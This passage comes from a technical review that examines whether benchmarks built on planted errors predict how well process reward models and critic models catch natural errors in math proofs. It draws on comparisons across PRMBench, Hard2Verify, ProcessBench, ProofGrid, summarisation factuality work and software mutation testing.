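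Marking the first error in every proof would let the judges concentrate on the mistake instead of having to find it. If a classifier that sees only surface features, such as word choice and step length, could distinguish planted errors from models' own mistakes much better than chance, the planted errors would be recognizable from how they were written. If only mathematicians could do so, the difference would more likely be mathematical, and planters could use the mathematicians' reasons to decide what to change.

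## Does finding planted errors predict finding natural ones?

A verifier's score on planted errors only roughly predicts how well it will find natural ones. Two PRMs with almost the same score on PRMBench, which has planted errors, are 24 points apart on Hard2Verify, which has natural ones.

Planted errors can be useful for testing even if they look artificial. For example, nobody would write "One of the four integers is a multiple of 5" when proving that 24 divides the product of four consecutive integers, but a verifier that checks every claim will catch this error and one that skims the proof won't. The careful verifier will probably catch more natural errors too. A set of natural-looking planted errors can still mislead, for example if it leaves out the kinds of mistake that the verifier misses.

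A test with planted errors may also predict which of two verifiers will find more natural errors without predicting how many either will find. The ranking is enough to choose between them, but estimating how many flawed proofs a verifier will miss requires its detection rate on natural errors.

### Scores on PRMBench and Hard2Verify

Song and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues tested five of the same models, four PRMs and the critic model DeepSeek-R1. The number in each PRM's name is its size in billions of parameters. PRMBench scores are PRMScores, and Hard2Verify scores are harmonic means of two accuracies.

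| Verifier | PRMBench | Hard2Verify, first error | Hard2Verify, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.8 | 45.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 32.5 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 8.4 | 34.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 61.1 | 7.5 | 12.9 |

The four PRMs rank in the same order on PRMBench and on Hard2Verify's first-error test. This is weak evidence that the ranking on planted errors predicts the ranking on natural ones, because the larger model in each family would probably win on any errors. If it always does, only six orders are possible, and two unrelated tests would agree by chance one time in six. The order also changes when the PRMs have to judge every step of Hard2Verify, where the smaller Qwen model beats the larger one.

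DeepSeek-R1 scores slightly below the largest PRM on planted errors but eight points above it at finding the first natural error. Song and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 of PRMBench's 6,216 items, so the small difference on planted errors may be due to chance.

The score gaps between verifiers change much more than their ranking. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B are 0.4 points apart on PRMBench and 24.1 points apart on Hard2Verify's first-error test. The benchmarks differ in more than whether their errors are planted or natural, so the change shouldn't be attributed entirely to that difference.

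Hard2Verify also has harder problems than PRMBench, drawn from recent olympiads rather than the MATH collection. ProcessBench has natural errors, as Hard2Verify does, but includes many easier problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 41 points lower on Hard2Verify.

The solutions are also written differently. Those behind PRMBench mostly have very short steps, while Pandit and colleagues asked for proofs in the style of an olympiad exam. A PRM that has learned to score short calculations may misjudge a paragraph of argument even if it contains no error.

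The scoring also exaggerates the gap. PRMScore gives relatively high scores to verifiers that accept nearly everything, whereas the first-error test requires them to find the exact step. Skywork-PRM-7B may also have had an unsuitable threshold on Hard2Verify. Its balanced accuracy (11.6) and harmonic mean (8.4) imply that its accuracies on correct and flawed solutions were about 18% and 5%, though not which was which. Either way, it rejected at least 82% of the fully correct solutions. Pandit and colleagues used a fixed threshold to turn a PRM's scores into verdicts, and a lower one might have avoided many of these rejections.

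PRMBench's own results for Skywork-PRM-7B vary just as much. The model's PRMScore is 65.1 in Song and colleagues' main results but 36.2 in their analysis of bias, where it accepted only 30.1% of correct steps. A different threshold could explain the discrepancy. If the lower score is correct, the two 7B models were not tied on planted errors.

PRMBench also counts redundancy as an error, which helps Skywork-PRM-7B. Skywork scores higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on redundancy (56.4 versus 49.0) and circular logic (62.8 versus 55.1). Excluding these two error types and the error-free solutions, the Qwen model leads by an average of only 1.6 points (68.4 versus 66.8).

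### Similar problems, different errors

ProcessBench allows a better comparison because one of its four parts uses problems from MATH, as PRMBench does. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) reports scores on both benchmarks for five PRMs fine-tuned from the same 7B model. The training data for two of these PRMs included artificial planning errors. Two are based on Math-Shepherd, a training set in which each step is labeled automatically by how often continuations from it reach the correct final answer.

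| PRM | PRMBench | ProcessBench, MATH part | ProcessBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B plus planning errors | 67.5 | 77.3 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 53.6 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd plus planning errors | 61.0 | 49.9 | 44.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 54.0 | 33.2 | 30.4 |

Nine of the ten pairs of PRMs rank in the same order on planted errors as on the natural errors in the MATH part of ProcessBench. Nine also match the order on the ProcessBench average, though a different pair is reversed. Both reversals are small (0.3 and 1.9 points). The planted test therefore ranks these PRMs fairly well, but five models, some of them variants of each other, are a small sample.

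Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B nearly tie on PRMBench, but the Qwen model leads by 24.0 points on the MATH part of ProcessBench too. Olympiad-level difficulty can't explain this gap, because the problems come from the same collection as PRMBench's. The scoring formula doesn't seem to explain it fully either. Skywork-PRM-7B has a slightly higher F1 for identifying wrong steps on PRMBench (40.9 compared with 39.4), but on the MATH part it located 43.8% of first errors, while the Qwen model located 68.0%.

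This is the best evidence from these benchmarks that two models can tie on planted errors and still differ in their ability to find natural ones. But the Qwen model may also have benefited from the style of the solutions. Models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions in ProcessBench, and Qwen's developers may have trained their PRM on similar ones. They haven't published the training data, so outsiders can't check this.

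Wang and colleagues' FormalRx-8B fits the same pattern, since it kept up with GPT-5-mini only on planted errors in Lean translations.

Other researchers have also tested PRMs on both benchmarks. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares PRMs trained on different kinds of step scores. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo scores, which are based on how often continuations succeed, did worse than one trained on scores for progress, both on PRMBench and on ProcessBench (27.7 compared with 36.6). *GPRM* (2026) describes a newer PRM that was also tested on both. These studies mostly cover specialised PRMs, so their results may not apply to the large general models that now do best as critics.

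#### Choosing between whole solutions

PRMBench scores don't predict how well a PRM picks the best of several natural solutions. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions that the model QwQ wrote for each problem. They then compared the PRMs' ranking on this task with their ranking on PRMBench using Somers' D, which is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average was −0.05, or almost no relationship. Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven (47.0) but chose a solution with the correct answer 74.3% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (73.4%).

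This doesn't show that planted errors are unrealistic, because the seven PRMs all scored between 72.7% and 75.1% on this task, which left little difference to predict. The task also gives a PRM full credit for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step. A proof verifier must reject such solutions, so a test of final answers is a poor substitute for a test on natural errors with known locations.

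### Marking natural errors automatically

Comparing planted and natural errors would be easier if a program could locate both. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduced ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks that include writing, checking and completing proofs. Most of the proofs are in NDL, a small formal language for propositional logic, which combines statements with words such as "and", "not" and "if". NDL's rules fit in a short prompt, so a model doesn't need to know Lean. A program can find the first mistake in any NDL proof.

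A strict checker stops at mistakes that few mathematicians would care about. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's plan for a proof was correct, but the proof itself grouped three statements joined by "and" as (*p* and *q*) and *r*, while NDL groups them as *p* and (*q* and *r*). The rule for taking the first part of such a statement then gave *p* instead of "*p* and *q*", and the checker rejected the step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second checker that repairs minor mistakes in syntax and the use of rules, and stops only at the first substantive error.

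The number of natural errors depends heavily on the checker. On the simplest proof-writing task, which has 400 problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 60% with the strict checker to 94% with the lenient one, so about 136 of its 160 failed proofs contained nothing worse than slips. A benchmark that used the strict checker's labels would mostly test whether verifiers notice slips in notation, so comparing its scores with scores on planted logical errors would be misleading.

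The lenient checker also leaves few flawed proofs by strong models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about four of the 400 problems, while GPT-4o failed on about 340, so natural errors from this task would come mainly from weaker models. To get flawed proofs in the style of the strongest models, a benchmark maker would have to plant the errors or use harder problems.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write an invalid inference in a proof but reject the same inference when they see it on its own. Whether a model catches an error thus depends partly on the context. This complicates comparisons based only on types of error, because the same invalid inference could be easier or harder to find when planted in an otherwise clean proof than when it occurs in the middle of a model's own argument.

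### Planted copies of a model's own errors

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* describes the most direct test of whether matching the form of natural errors is enough. The researchers wanted to teach small models to correct their own mistakes without reinforcement learning. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles in which each move fills a cell that has only one possible number.

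They began with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and trained two versions of each. They trained one version only on correct solutions. For the other, 20% of the training solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The training rewarded the model for producing the admission and the correction, but not the error.

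The researchers based the planted multiplication errors on mistakes that trained models had made, such as carrying a digit wrongly. To check whether the planted errors matched real ones, they took 100 faulty solutions from each model that had been trained only on correct solutions. They generated 10,000 planted errors at the point just before each solution's first error and looked for an exact copy of the model's mistake. They found one for 95.3% of Qwen's mistakes, 96.0% of Llama's and 99.0% of Gemma's.

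Many of the matches appeared far more often than once in 10,000 attempts, a rate that could be too low to learn from. For 70% of Qwen's mistakes and 30% of Gemma's, the exact wrong line made up more than 15% of the planted errors generated at that point.

The test of correction used solutions that stopped right after their first error, which was either planted or made by the model trained on correct solutions. The model trained on planted errors then continued each solution. It counted as recognising the error if it used its next step to acknowledge a mistake, and as correcting the error if the step after that was right.

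| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

Qwen would have looked excellent at finding mistakes if it had been tested only on planted Sudoku errors. Training on planted errors also improved final answers very little. Accuracy rose by less than five percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

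The researchers first suspected that checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it, which would make mistakes hard for the model to notice. They added Sudoku because a move is much easier to check than to find, but the problem persisted. They now attribute it to the context in which natural errors occur.

A sum from their multiplication example shows how context could matter. The correct result of 9,872 + 86,380 is 96,252, and a planted carrying error changes it to 106,252. A model that can do this sum gets 96,252 when it recalculates, so it detects the mismatch. A model that wrote 106,252 on its own probably gets 106,252 again and finds no mismatch, even though the error on the page is identical. In line with this explanation, models that flagged a mistake of their own without correcting it almost always repeated the original wrong step.

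However, the researchers made the exact comparison of overlap only for multiplication, while the largest drop, from 94% to 8%, was on Sudoku. Part of that drop may be because the planted Sudoku errors were a poor match for natural ones.

They also tried using language models to plant more realistic errors. In early experiments, the planted errors were often implausible or identified as mistakes in the generated text.

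#### Checking someone else's proof

These results are most relevant when the same model, or a closely related one, writes and checks a proof. A verifier from another family may calculate 96,252 correctly and find the mistake, in which case the natural error is no harder for it than the planted one. How well a verifier's performance on planted errors predicts its performance on natural ones could therefore depend on which model wrote the proofs.

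The task also differs from verification because the model had to interrupt its own solution, whereas a verifier gets a finished proof and is explicitly asked to look for errors. The test solutions all ended in errors, so the results don't measure false alarms, and a model that wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" after every step would have had a perfect recognition rate.

The models were also very small, and the tasks have rules that determine whether each step is correct, so the study doesn't show how large the gap would be for a current model reading olympiad proofs. It does show that planted errors can match natural ones almost exactly in wording and still be much easier to catch. Even if a classifier couldn't tell the two kinds of error apart, one kind could still be harder to catch.

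### Training on one kind and testing on the other

If finding planted errors and finding natural ones require the same skill, training on one should improve performance on the other. Pisano and Navigli tested this with errors in planning problems, such as rearranging stacked blocks, instead of proofs. Each step in these problems is an action, and a program can determine exactly whether the action is possible and whether it helps, so the labels don't depend on human judgment.

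At each point in a problem, their program tried random actions as well as the best one and scored them by rule. An impossible action, such as lifting a block with another on top of it, got 0. An action that made the goal unreachable got 0.25, one that the plan would later have to undo got 0.5, and a harmless detour got 0.75. Only an action on a shortest route to the goal got 1. The program then translated the actions into sentences, producing about a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems.

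They added this material to existing training data and compared the resulting PRMs with ones trained without it. The table shows scores before and after the addition. The planning test uses new problems, including some of a puzzle type the PRMs hadn't seen.

| Existing training | Planning test | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (Qwen) | 1.5 → 89.5 | 54.0 → 61.0 | 30.4 → 44.0 |
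| PRM800K (Qwen) | 40.2 → 85.8 | Not tested | 60.6 → 62.9 |
| PRM800K (Llama) | 57.0 → 86.8 | Not tested | 46.9 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.7 → 91.2 | 65.5 → 67.5 | 73.5 → 73.6 |

Some of the skill seems to transfer, since every ProcessBench score went up. But how much a score improves on artificial errors barely predicts how much it improves on natural ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gained about 60 points on the planning test but only 0.1 on ProcessBench.

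The largest gain on ProcessBench is also less impressive than it looks. Averaged over the four collections, the Math-Shepherd model located 20.8% of errors before the addition and 31.4% after it, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 96.6% to 85.9%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, stayed at about 58.6%, and only their harmonic mean rose. The model must have found some real errors, because rejecting solutions at random steps would rarely have hit the labelled one. But a stricter threshold for the original model might have produced a similar trade-off without new training.

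The Qwen model trained on PRM800K gives clearer evidence of transfer, at least on easy problems. Adding the planning data raised the share of errors it located in grade-school problems from 58.0% to 67.6%, and it also accepted slightly more correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, its score fell from 53.2 to 51.6. This model learned from human labels on natural errors, and even without the planning data it scored much higher than the Math-Shepherd model did with it (60.6 compared with 44.0). The artificial errors were a useful addition to human labels but did not replace them.

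Pisano and Navigli also read 100 examples from several benchmarks and models. They report that the PRMs trained with planning data were better at catching solutions that set up the problem wrongly, for instance by adding an unjustified constraint. This is an impression from a small sample, and they give no count, but it would be encouraging if it held up, since planted errors in proofs seldom include such faults. They suggest that planning problems teach a PRM to check whether the conditions for a step hold.

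*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) reports more success outside mathematics. The researchers developed a method for judging which steps in a chain of reasoning are true, mainly using chains they had corrupted themselves. They then tested it on chains that the model Qwen3-4B had written for logic puzzles and commonsense questions. The method still clearly outperformed a simpler one that learns from examples in the prompt, so results on the planted errors predicted which of the two would do better on natural ones.

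Transfer in the opposite direction may be easier. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained a model to check its own answers, so the errors it learned from were natural. The model was then given partial solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted mistakes, and had to continue them. It reached the right answer significantly more often than the original model, while models trained only to write solutions improved little or got worse. This test measures more than finding the error, because the model also has to solve the rest of the problem. Still, the result fits the explanation from the multiplication example. A model that has learned to catch mistakes it tends to accept should more easily catch ones that contradict what it would have written.

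### Summaries and software

Summarization researchers ran into the same problem earlier. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained models to detect factual errors in summaries of news articles. They made some of the training errors by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, and others by using low-ranked paraphrases from a language model. The detectors were over 90% accurate on new errors made in the same ways.

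On errors that summarisation models had made themselves, accuracy was about 75% for one collection of news summaries, CNN/Daily Mail, and between 51% and 54% for another, XSum, where guessing would have given 50%. XSum's summaries are single sentences that depart further from the article's wording, and models trained on them often invent information. Swapping a name doesn't reproduce this kind of error. When Goyal and Durrett instead trained a detector on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries, its accuracy was 78.7%.

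However, the best detector trained on natural XSum errors was 55.9% accurate on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 76.7% for the best detector trained on planted errors. Natural errors from a different source can therefore be worse training data than planted ones. For proofs, this suggests that a benchmark of natural errors made by one model on one kind of problem may also fail to predict how well a verifier will do on other models' errors or other kinds of problem.

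Software testing is a more favourable case. Programmers have long judged test suites by planting small faults in a program, called mutants, and counting how many the tests detect. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared this measure with the detection of 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the study accounted for how much of the code each suite ran. A test suite runs the program and compares its output with the expected result, so it doesn't matter whether a fault looks plausible. A language model reading a proof can miss an error because it looks plausible, so the link between planted and natural errors is less certain for proofs than for programs.
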